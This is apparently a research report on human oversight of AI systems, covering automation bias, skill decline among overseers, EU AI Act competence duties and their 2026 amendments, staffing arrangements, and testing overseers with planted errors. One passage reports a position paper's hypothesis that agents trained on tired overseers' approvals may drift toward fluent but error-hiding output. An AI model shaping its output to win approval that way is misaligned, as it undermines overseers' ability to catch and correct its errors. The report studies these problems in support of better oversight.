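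Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, makes a similar point in a study of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Two people may submit equally good work with AI's help, even if one used it to learn and the other to avoid practising. Yao suggests that tests without AI can help tell them apart. Codeforces doesn't record who used AI, so Yao had to infer it from signs such as a sudden drop in failed attempts.

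Programmers report both learning less and learning more when they work with AI. Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported learning fewer programming languages, or learning them more superficially. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, some of whom said they had learned new skills with AI and taken on work that had been beyond them. People can feel they have learned a lot and still be unable to find an error, so neither survey shows how well they would oversee an AI.

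### The case that oversight itself does the damage

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. It concerns AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human involvement and ask for approval along the way. Users get so many approval requests that they stop reading them closely. They also do less of the work themselves, so experienced users lose skill and newcomers may never learn enough to judge what the agent does.

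Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI systems, which developers often train on people's reactions to them. If tired overseers approve whatever looks fluent, and a developer counts those approvals as successes, training may push the agent towards confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Its errors would then become harder to catch while its overseers' skills declined. They present this as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

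Their evidence does not fully support their slogan. For instance, they cite experienced developers who assume that an agent's code is correct once it passes a set of tests. Those developers may be taking a shortcut, and may still be able to find the error if they looked. To show that overseeing an AI reduces the ability to oversee it, researchers would need to give the same people wrong recommendations before and after months of oversight, and compare them with people who had kept doing the work by hand. None of the studies described here did this.

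Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply, first, that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and second, that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The first reply is a persuasive argument that overseeing agents is difficult, but it doesn't show that people's skills will decline. The colonoscopy studies suggest that whether skills decline varies.

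### Skills for catching errors and skills for taking over

An overseer who only has to reject a recommendation needs fewer skills than one who must then do the work. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. The pilots they studied had kept their steering skills, which are mainly useful for taking over, better than their skills in navigating and diagnosing faults, which also help in catching a computer's mistakes.

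| Work | Useful for catching errors | Needed mainly for taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Flying an airliner | Knowing where the aircraft should be; comparing instruments | Precise handling of the controls |
| Running a chemical plant | Knowing how readings should change; diagnosing faults | Timing and size of manual adjustments |
| Programming | Reading and debugging code; understanding the design | Remembering exact commands |
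| Reading mammograms | Reading the scan | Little beyond reading the scan |

The division between the columns is rough. Kessel and Wickens's experiment suggests that steering by hand can improve later monitoring, so skills in the right-hand column may also help people catch errors. In mammography, the two columns contain almost the same skills, so a hospital can't let its radiologists lose the skill of reading scans, even if they only oversee the AI.

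Some organisations could ask overseers only to raise an alarm and leave the takeover to someone more experienced. But Bainbridge pointed out that this person's skills also decline without practice.

### How much practice keeps a skill

None of the AI studies described here varied how often people worked unaided, so they don't show whether an hour a week is enough, but aviation research offers some guidance. In Mengelkoch and colleagues' experiment, thinking skills faded after four months without flying. The US rules that Casner and colleagues describe allowed shorter breaks for flying that takes more thought. A pilot could go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but could go only six months and still fly by instruments.

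Other skills last longer. Casner and colleagues cite a study in an anaesthesia journal by Boet and colleagues (2011), which found that people retained complex procedural skills for at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator. An employer therefore can't apply an interval from aviation to radiology or benefit claims without testing it.

The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. Most of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, so they moved the controls while a computer decided where to steer. Casner and colleagues think this probably doesn't keep pilots' instrument-scanning skills sharp. A caseworker who types up decisions an AI has already made would get equally little practice in deciding.

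Even practice with failures may not help if it is too narrow. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the rest. The comparison involves few pilots and relies on their memories. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, which would fit the Berlin finding that people became more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced.

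Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. She thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but only a realistic one could teach fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she also wanted trainers to teach general problem-solving strategies. Some operators may welcome time on manual control, since the night shift at one plant she knew of switched the process to manual when no managers were present.

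Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, but they don't say how often. Refresher practice also depends on people having learned the skill in the first place. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied had all learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, and the researchers warn that their findings may not apply if airlines cut back that early training.

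### When a skill may not be worth keeping

If an AI is reliable enough, losing some oversight skill does little harm. Suppose that disuse lowers the share of the AI's errors that an overseer catches from 60% to 40%. Ten more errors per 1,000 cases would get through if the AI errs 5% of the time, but only two more if it errs 1% of the time.

Practising on real cases also causes errors if the person is less accurate than the AI. Suppose a doctor who is wrong 10% of the time unaided handles 100 of every 1,000 patients without the AI, and that this keeps her hit rate at 60%. Leaving wrong overrides aside, the totals per 1,000 patients are:

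| AI error rate | Errors without practice | Errors with practice on real patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 28 |
| 1% | 6 | 13.6 |

With the less accurate AI, the practice prevents barely more errors than it causes, and with the more accurate one, it more than doubles the number of errors. The doctor could avoid these extra errors by practising on old cases with known outcomes, which would also give her the feedback that ordinary work often lacks. Or she could read each new scan before opening the AI's answer, though this would take more of her time. In the heart-sound experiment, answering first did not help people resist a failing AI, but the experiment lasted only one session, so it could not show whether the habit preserves skill over years.

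These averages don't capture what happens when the AI stops working or a software update makes it much worse. A hospital can switch off a faulty AI in a minute, but it may need months to retrain staff who can no longer read scans alone. Average error rates become a poorer guide to the value of keeping the skill as failures get rarer and more damaging. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that nobody has yet demonstrated AI reliable enough to make oversight unnecessary.

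Overseers can't keep every skill that an AI replaces, and trying to may be pointless. Bainbridge observed that when a computer works faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result is acceptable. A caseworker may no longer need to calculate a benefit by hand, but she should still be able to see that a payment of zero is wrong for an eligible family with no income.

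## What do laws and licensing rules require overseers to know or to have done?

To help public agencies employ people who can spot wrong decisions, lawmakers can require overseers to be competent and let the employer decide what that means. They can also require experience doing the work or a formal qualification, such as a degree or licence, which an inspector can verify from a certificate. US aviation rules combine a licence with recent practice, so a pilot who has not flown for more than six months may not fly by instruments. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be competent, but its articles on oversight don't specify how people should acquire that competence.

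### What the AI Act requires of suppliers and users

The Act divides oversight duties between the *provider*, roughly the company that develops and supplies an AI system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. If a city buys software to assess benefit claims, the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the legal text as of July 2026, lists what providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to do. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of the kind of knowledge each ability requires, because the Act does not classify the abilities that way.

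| What the system must enable an overseer to do | What the overseer mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Understand what the AI can and cannot do, and detect anomalies | System knowledge, plus enough domain expertise to recognise an anomaly |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Explicit knowledge, which a short briefing can provide |
| Interpret the AI's output correctly | System knowledge and some domain expertise |
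| Decide not to use the AI, or override its output | Authority, and the ability to judge a single recommendation |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A working control, and knowing when to use it |

These requirements concern what the system makes possible. A provider could supply a clear manual and a reliable stop button, and the city could still assign oversight to somebody who cannot tell a wrong decision from a right one. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

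### Does competence mean having done the work?

Neither article mentions hands-on experience, and neither defines competence. Article 26 lists competence and training separately, so competence probably means more than having taken a course. But people could acquire it through practice or study, and a good test could reveal it either way.

The word "necessary" may matter more, because it ties competence to the particular job. If an AI's mistake can be found only by reading the scan again, a hospital would struggle to argue that someone who cannot read scans is competent to oversee the AI. But a city could reasonably appoint someone who has never processed a claim if the mistakes to be caught break a written rule, such as an income limit. On this reading, the Act requires hands-on experience only where people cannot check the AI's work without it. Lawyers would then need evidence of whether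 each task can be checked without that experience. Gaube and colleagues list "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the fundamental questions that still need answers.

Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and activities. One hospital could appoint senior radiologists as overseers and another newly trained ones, and both could claim to comply.

An inspector would find it hard to prove either of them wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that it is still hard to set clear standards for effective oversight, or for how well overseers must understand a system's limits. A single standard for everyone would not work, because the same person can improve one AI's results and worsen another's. If all mistakes do equal harm, the overseer in the first section's example, who worsened the results of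 an AI that errs 5% of the time, would improve the results of one that errs 10% of the time.

Some of a deployer's duties also go beyond single recommendations. Deployers must monitor how the system is working. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, even when they follow its instructions, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, where they control them. (For banks and other financial institutions, following the governance rules in financial services law fulfils the monitoring duty.)

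Staff at the Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline corrected many wrong scores without discovering that the tool was misreading its inputs. A European agency in that position could have a competent overseer for each call and still fail to report the fault. It would also need someone who knew the system well enough to see what the errors had in common.

### Two people must confirm a biometric match

The Act has a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

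An invented example shows what the second person adds. Suppose a system scans 50,000 passers-by, five of whom are on a watchlist. It recognises all five but also wrongly matches one in every thousand of the others, or about 50 people. Most matches are therefore wrong, so the overseer's main job is to reject false ones. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, one checker would let about 10 through, while two who err independently would let through only about 2. Two checkers would also reject more of the true matches. If each confirms 90% of those, both will confirm only 81%.

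Two people comparing the same pair of photographs may be prone to the same errors, especially if both know that the system has declared a match. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS) on mistaken assumptions about oversight, describes two kinds of double check. In a sequential check, one person reviews the other's decision. In a parallel check, both decide without knowing what the other thinks, so the first judgement can't influence the second. The Act's word "separately" fits a parallel check better, but the article doesn't expressly forbid the two people from seeing each other's answers.

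The rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where a double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards are among the most obvious users of such systems, so the exception could cover many of the matches that affect people most.

### Awareness of automation bias

Many experiments have found automation bias, so Article 14 addresses a real problem. But it requires only that the system enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, and there is little reason to think that awareness is enough. In one of the Berlin experiments, when the aid first missed a fault, most of the students who had only been warned about such failures missed it too, while most of those who had experienced them in training caught it.

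The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that operators' training include examples of the system's wrong recommendations and instruction in how to respond to at least the most common failures. Training should also cover how the system works, what its operators may do, and which kind of mistake matters more, which might be false fraud alerts that block a customer's payments in banking or missed cancers in breast screening. The EDPS also recommends giving operators criteria for judging decisions that have no objectively right answer.

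This advice has better experimental support than the Act's reference to awareness, at least for the kinds of failure that trainees have practised. But the EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so employers can't treat its list as the meaning of "training" in Article 26.

Article 14 also mentions tools that help overseers interpret an AI's output, but such tools can mislead people too. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for imaginary patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. A provider could therefore supply an interpretation tool that makes some errors harder to catch.

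### What the 2026 amendments changed

As of October 2026, employers do not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for overseers of high-risk systems. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as assessing benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Omnibus attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities, not to any new finding about oversight.

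If a provider put a model of AI system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged tool without having to show under Article 26 that its overseers are competent. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

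The updated text in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendments did not change the wording of the competence requirement. But the Omnibus changed where the requirement will apply. It moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and told the Commission to add requirements to the separate law on machinery. Those additions must reflect Article 14, but Article 26 is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over. A factory may therefore get a machine designed for oversight but have no duty under the AI Act to appoint a competent overseer.

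Similarly, the Commission must take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components in aircraft, but aviation law still determines what pilots must know or have done.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, a broader duty that covers staff who use any AI system, including an ordinary chatbot. Organisations used to have to ensure that these staff had enough *AI literacy*, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Now organisations must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

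Organisations must still consider people's experience when planning these measures, but only to tailor the training. They do not have to choose experienced people. The stated reason for the change was the burden on companies, especially small ones. The Omnibus cites no evidence on whether AI literacy helps people catch errors, and the studies described earlier give only limited support for relying on it. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still scored lower when a chatbot's advice contained mistakes.

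*AI literacy*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains what remains of the duty. Organisations need no standard course, outside certificate or AI officer. The regulator suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the organisation's own systems and their risks, and then training people for their particular roles. It recommends recording who took part, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if somebody is harmed. Attendance records would not show whether a caseworker can recognise a wrong decision.

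According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, authorities could enforce the Article 4 literacy duty from 2 August 2026. Until the high-risk rules apply, this duty is the Act's main provision on what an overseer knows. Once those rules apply, a deployer could comply with Article 4 by offering a course but still break Article 26 by assigning oversight to someone who learned too little from it.

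### Guidance that does not yet define competence

Official guidance could make "necessary competence" more precise, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, explain which systems count as high-risk. They leave the requirements for those systems and the duties of deployers to later guidelines. The Commission already had to issue guidelines on Article 14, and the Omnibus has since added Article 26 to the provisions they must cover.

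Under the May drafts, the law firm Arthur Cox explains, putting a person in the process does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because it does not change what the system is for. A bank that has a loan officer approve each decision by a high-risk lending tool must still follow the high-risk rules, which include human oversight.

Even final guidelines from the Commission would not settle whether overseers need practical experience, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. If the guidelines mention practical experience as an example of competence, a company could still argue in court that its overseers are competent without it.

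### When competent people still fail

Several of the EDPS's cases suggest that authority and support can matter as much as competence. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a system that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the system, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. An adviser with years of experience might have seen that a category was wrong and still left it in place.

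In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a system compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency and issued debt notices, often without adequate human review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) believes that staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to stop wrong notices. But management set targets for how many notices staff processed, and a rule requiring more experience would not have removed those targets.

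Lack of training was a more direct problem in the Basque Country, where police and later judges used a tool to estimate the risk of severe violence between partners. They reportedly often had too little training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them in their decisions. They presumably knew a good deal about their own work, but they lacked largely explicit knowledge, such as what a particular score meant.

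Experienced professionals may also fail to notice discrimination, one of the harms that Article 14 aims to prevent. The EDPS describes a study by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. One possible reason is that a single rejection can look ordinary, and the discrimination appears only when someone compares many applicants.

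The EDPS thinks effective oversight might require someone with domain expertise where nobody can understand or challenge a decision without it, as with magnetic resonance scans or credit scores. It bases this on an untested argument by Sterz and colleagues. This view is more specific than Article 26, but it doesn't settle whether the expert must have practised.

Its case studies can't fill this gap, because they illustrate what went wrong but don't compare overseers with different backgrounds. The EDPS also correctly cites the mammogram study as evidence that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to automation bias, but the study also found that very experienced radiologists fixed more than twice as many of the AI's errors as inexperienced ones did.

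Regulators can't easily judge overseers' competence from routine records, such as how often they follow a tool's recommendations. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Suppose a tool of this kind gives yes-or-no recommendations and is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the police override it 50 times. The agreement rate would be 95% whichever cases they chose to override. If every override hit an error, all the final decisions would be correct. If the overrides fell at random, they would fix 2 or 3 errors and create about 47 new ones.

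### What certificates and hours can show

A rule that requires a certificate or a minimum number of hours avoids some of this uncertainty, because an inspector can check either without testing anyone. But the certificate has to cover the right skill. In the study of vault judges, those with a higher judging licence tended to detect errors better, but those who could perform the skill themselves did not. For an overseer, the closest equivalent to that licence would be a qualification in checking AI recommendations, including wrong ones, rather than a general degree in the field.

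Hours of experience are a poor guide to skill if people spend them watching a machine do the work. The airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator study had long careers, but nearly all of them made significant navigation errors without the flight management computer. A 5,000-hour minimum would have excluded few pilots with careers that long and would not have restored the lost skill. A rule requiring recent practice without the computer would have been more relevant, though the study did not test how much practice pilots need.

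Even relevant hours of experience may not include time with the system being overseen. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. According to the EDPS, pilots struggled to override it in an emergency because they had inadequate training and too little information about how it worked. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Airline pilots must have a licence and many hours of flying, but a pilot can gain both before the manufacturer has written the software. Rules that require hands-on experience therefore need to separately require knowledge of each new system.

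## How should oversight be staffed, trained and tested?

The AI Act leaves employers to work out what makes an overseer competent. They would do better to start with the errors they want to catch than with a job title, because each kind of error leaves different evidence, and even a senior radiologist, for example, sees only some of it.

The table below matches five kinds of error to people who could catch them. The matches are inferences from the evidence in the earlier sections, and nobody has tested them as a staffing plan.

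| Kind of error | Example | What would reveal it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake visible in the raw evidence | A tool marks part of the scalp as a tumour | Looking at the scan | A practised expert |
| A broken rule | A benefits tool applies the wrong income limit | Comparing the decision with the rule | A trained reviewer with a checklist |
| A fact missing from the data | An applicant lost her job yesterday | Talking to her | Someone on the spot, such as her caseworker |
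| A rising error rate | A mammogram tool gets worse after the hospital buys new scanners | A tally of errors over thousands of scans | Someone who monitors the statistics |
| A blind spot that the AI and the experts share | An early cancer that neither recognises | What later happens to the patients | Someone who checks outcomes independently |

The support for these matches is uneven. Experiments that gave people wrong advice support matching visible mistakes with practised experts, though even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study fixed fewer than half of the AI's errors. The child-welfare hotline is a real case of staff making up for missing facts. Matching broken rules with checklists rests mostly on reasoning, since none of the experiments compared checklist reviewers with experts.

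Errors that the AI and its human reviewer both miss are the hardest to staff for. When the AI and the radiologist both clear a patient, nothing prompts anyone to look again, so a hospital has to follow up a large random sample of these patients. If it follows up 300 and finds no missed cancers, the true rate of missed cancers could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of finding none. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, it would have to follow up about 3,000 patients and find no missed cancers.

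### Three staffing arrangements and their costs

The simplest arrangement is to have one expert review every recommendation. Everyone knows who is responsible, and the expert can catch visible mistakes and many broken rules. But expert time is expensive, and someone who sees one case at a time will probably not notice a slowly rising error rate.

A hospital can pair the expert with a person who monitors the system. In Gaube and colleagues' sketch for an AI that looks for bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for drift. If the officer finds a pattern of errors, a committee can restrict the AI to certain patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it and report the fault to the supplier. The hospital must pay for the second person and for someone to establish the correct diagnoses that the officer needs. When Gaube and colleagues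 worked through a similar plan for hiring software, they also found a risk that each of two official overseers would leave the job to the other.

In the third arrangement, generalists review everything and pass doubtful cases to an expert. Suppose the AI errs 5% of the time, and a generalist refers half of the AI's errors and 10% of its correct recommendations. The expert corrects 60% of the errors she receives and overrides 5% of the correct recommendations she receives, like the overseer in the first section's example.

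| Per 1,000 recommendations | Expert reviews all | Generalist refers doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the expert reads | 1,000 | 120 |
| AI errors corrected | 30 | 15 |
| Errors created by wrong overrides | 47.5 | about 5 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 67.5 | about 40 |

Referral catches half as many errors but still gives better results in this example, because the expert has far fewer chances to override a correct recommendation. If a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a wrong override, having the expert read everything works better. The example also assumes that the expert does equally well on the referred cases, which may be harder than average. A generalist will tend to refer cases that break a rule and let through the mistakes that only an expert can see, so referral suits benefit claims better than mammograms.

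### Proposals that still need testing

Researchers published several plans for organising oversight in 2025 and 2026, but have hardly tested whether these plans help people catch errors. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for an organisation to record who monitors the AI, which signals they receive, when they intervene and how they report problems. The researchers filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Doing so exposed confusion over responsibility in the hiring case, but they did not measure how well anyone oversaw the AI.

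Faas and colleagues asked the psychologists and computer scientists in their grading workshops, all of whom had graded before, to design a better screen for reviewing the AI's grades. One participant said the existing layout looked so much like an ordinary exam that it created the urge to re-mark every test. The participants' designs separated out unusual answers, such as those with zero or full points, and included a button to change a grade but none to accept it, so that nobody would feel obliged to approve every test.

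One participant wanted to start with the grades in which the AI had least confidence. This would save time if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. But the AI in the radiography study misdiagnosed one patient with high confidence, and this approach would have left that patient until near the end. Faas and colleagues present their twelve design considerations as points for reflection. They did not test whether people catch more errors with the new screens.

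Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, propose relying less on people's vigilance and building in steps that the software cannot pass without a human decision. When researchers use AI to analyse interviews, for example, it may suggest categories for sorting what people said, but it can't apply them until a person has settled the categories and discussed them with others in the field. Practice with failures reduced commission errors in the Berlin experiments, so Lehle and Kaesmayr go too far when they say that training cannot repair the weakness of ordinary monitoring. A tired person can also still approve whatever is on the screen at a compulsory step, and Lehle and Kaesmayr state that they have not validated their proposal empirically.

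### Training for particular errors

An employer can use the same list of errors to plan training. Reviewers who look for broken rules need the rules and practice in applying a checklist. Those who look for mistakes in scans need to have read many scans and learned how those cases turned out, and they need to keep practising. Everyone needs a briefing on the particular AI and, as the Berlin experiments suggest, practice with each kind of error it may make.

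A partner at the consultancy KPMG India, writing in Business Today, recommends rotating staff through hands-on work, having them review cases alongside the AI, and building libraries of cases with planted errors. These recommendations are opinion rather than evidence, but following them would give newcomers some of the practice that automation takes away.

### Planted errors at airports

Airports have long tested their screeners with fictional threats. In *threat image projection* (TIP), an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales connect it with suggestions about radar monitoring and industrial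 inspection that Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. To check whether screeners' scores on these images predicted how well they detected real threats, they compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation above average had about 46% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%.

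So the scores help distinguish better screeners from worse ones. They don't give the share of real threats a screener would catch, because screeners found fewer items in the covert tests than in TIP. The study covers one airport, and its screeners search for objects instead of judging recommendations. It is still much better evidence than any of the new oversight proposals has. Maguire and Dunn evaluated the method for the US Federal Aviation Administration on a baggage scanner that detects explosives automatically, a setting closer to AI oversight.

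Planted threats also give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, since real bombs are rare. Kahneman and Klein consider this kind of feedback necessary for skill. An overseer who learns within seconds that she missed a planted error can look at the case again while she still remembers how she judged it.

### How many planted errors a test needs

A score based on a handful of planted errors is mostly luck. Suppose an employer wants to estimate an overseer's hit rate *h* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence. The number of planted errors it needs is approximately

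*n* = 1.96² × *h*(1 − *h*)/*m*²

Measuring a hit rate of 60% to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 92 planted errors (3.84 × 0.24/0.01). If the employer plants one error in every hundred cases, the overseer has to review 9,200 cases, which takes 230 working days at 40 a day. Even then, the test could not reliably distinguish her from a colleague who scored 50%, because the margin for the difference between two such scores is about 14 points.

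Airport screeners get through cases much faster. Screeners in Buser and colleagues' study saw an average of 345 planted threats every six months, at a target rate of 2.9% of bags, which implies that each screened about 12,000 bags in that time.

Buser and colleagues also calculated how many planted threats it takes to compare screeners with one another. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. A test with *k* times as many items as one with reliability *r* has a reliability of

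*kr*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

In the first six months, 93 planted threats gave screeners' scores a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Four times as many would give about 0.9, which Buser and colleagues consider ideal when a score affects someone's job. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 required 728 planted threats, more than any screener had seen. Most screeners were scoring so high by then that there was little difference between them to measure.

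An employer with slower work can test the team instead of the individual. If ten overseers each see about nine planted errors over 23 working days, they provide enough data to estimate the team's average hit rate. The employer can instead hold separate test sessions with old cases. If 92 of 300 old cases contain errors, an overseer can finish in about eight days. But she will probably be more alert than usual because almost a third of the recommendations are wrong, as the participants in the laboratory experiments may have been.

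### Counting wrong overrides too

Tests, like training exercises, need correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. On a test containing only planted errors, an overseer who catches 80% of errors but wrongly overrides 25% of correct recommendations would outscore one who catches 60% and wrongly overrides 5%. But if the AI erred 5% of the time, the first overseer would fix 40 errors in 1,000 recommendations and create about 238, while the second would fix 30 and create about 48. The first is also worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, with a *d′* of about 1.5 compared with 1.9.

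Buser and colleagues could not calculate how often airport screeners raised false alarms because the system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained too much liquid, or electronics that the passenger should have taken out. They suggest using complete, prepared images of bags, some with a threat and some known to be safe. The equivalent for AI oversight is a set of old cases in which a biopsy or other outcome has confirmed that the AI was right. An employer would need about 456 of these cases to estimate a wrong-override rate of 5% to within two percentage points.

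### Objections to planted errors

People are more likely to find something when they expect it, so planting errors changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. If an AI errs 1% of the time and the employer adds one planted error per hundred cases, overseers see about twice as many errors and may catch a larger share of them than they would without the planted ones. This is good for safety, and airports use threat image projection (TIP) partly because people tend to miss rare targets. But an employer who stops planting errors cannot assume that the hit rate will stay the same.

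Planted errors may also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 professional screeners 600 threat image projection images, with and without the planted threat. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle beside a neatly placed laptop and belt. (Buser and colleagues cite the same team's earlier work for a figure of one in three, but Riz à Porta and colleagues report that work's figure as one in six.) Badly aligned items were easier to spot, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without them the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

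Realistic test errors could be harder to create for AI recommendations than for bomb detection. A planted image of a bomb still shows a bomb, but someone who invents a wrong diagnosis may produce an error the AI would never make. An employer can avoid this by reusing the AI's own past mistakes. However, these include only mistakes that somebody has already discovered, so a high score is little evidence that experts would catch errors caused by a blind spot they share with the AI.

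Overseers' scores can also rise because they come to recognize the test items. Hit rates at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much was due to skill and how much to familiarity with the pictures, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find.

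If the employer plants one error per hundred cases, the added workload is modest, but the software must withdraw each error before it can affect a patient or an applicant. The feedback also needs careful wording. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who is told that a bag contains no planted threat may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Similarly, an overseer who rejects a real recommendation and reads "no planted error" might conclude that the AI was right, when nobody yet knows whether it was.

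Someone also has to use the test results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) collect complete TIP results and analyse them nationally. According to HSToday, incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading had left the TSA with incomplete data for every year from 2009 to 2014.

### Time, evidence and authority

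A good test score shows what an overseer can do under test conditions, but at work she also needs enough time for each decision. The KPMG partner warns that a team used to reviewing 50 decisions a day may soon face 500. For one person working eight hours, that would cut the time per decision from almost ten minutes to less than one. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, similarly told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, according to a summary by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025).

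Attention also fades over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, by 2% at first and then faster. EU rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, though the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time. A radiology department should test the 20-minute limit before adopting it, but an employer could compare hit rates early and late in a shift.

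Overseers need access to the raw evidence too. Without the county's original records, the hotline staff would have found it much harder to correct the wrong scores.

Finally, overseers need the authority to override the AI, and must be able to do so without being punished. ECGI's *Regulating “Humans in the Loop”* explains that Washington State's facial-recognition law essentially requires a reviewer who has the authority to alter the decision. But a law cannot as easily remove a manager's disapproval or the overseer's own reluctance. One participant in Faas and colleagues' study felt bad about taking away points that the AI had wrongly awarded, because the student would have kept them if nobody had checked.

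A test can separate lack of skill from lack of authority by asking overseers both whether a recommendation is wrong and whether they would override it. One group in the grading workshops made a similar distinction between finding errors and fixing them. If overseers recognise 80% of planted errors but would override only 40%, more training or more experienced staff will not solve the employer's problem.

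### Spending the money on better AI instead

Green (2022) surveyed 40 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people are unable to do the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) point out the irony that people now have to oversee algorithms that were supposed to make up for human shortcomings.

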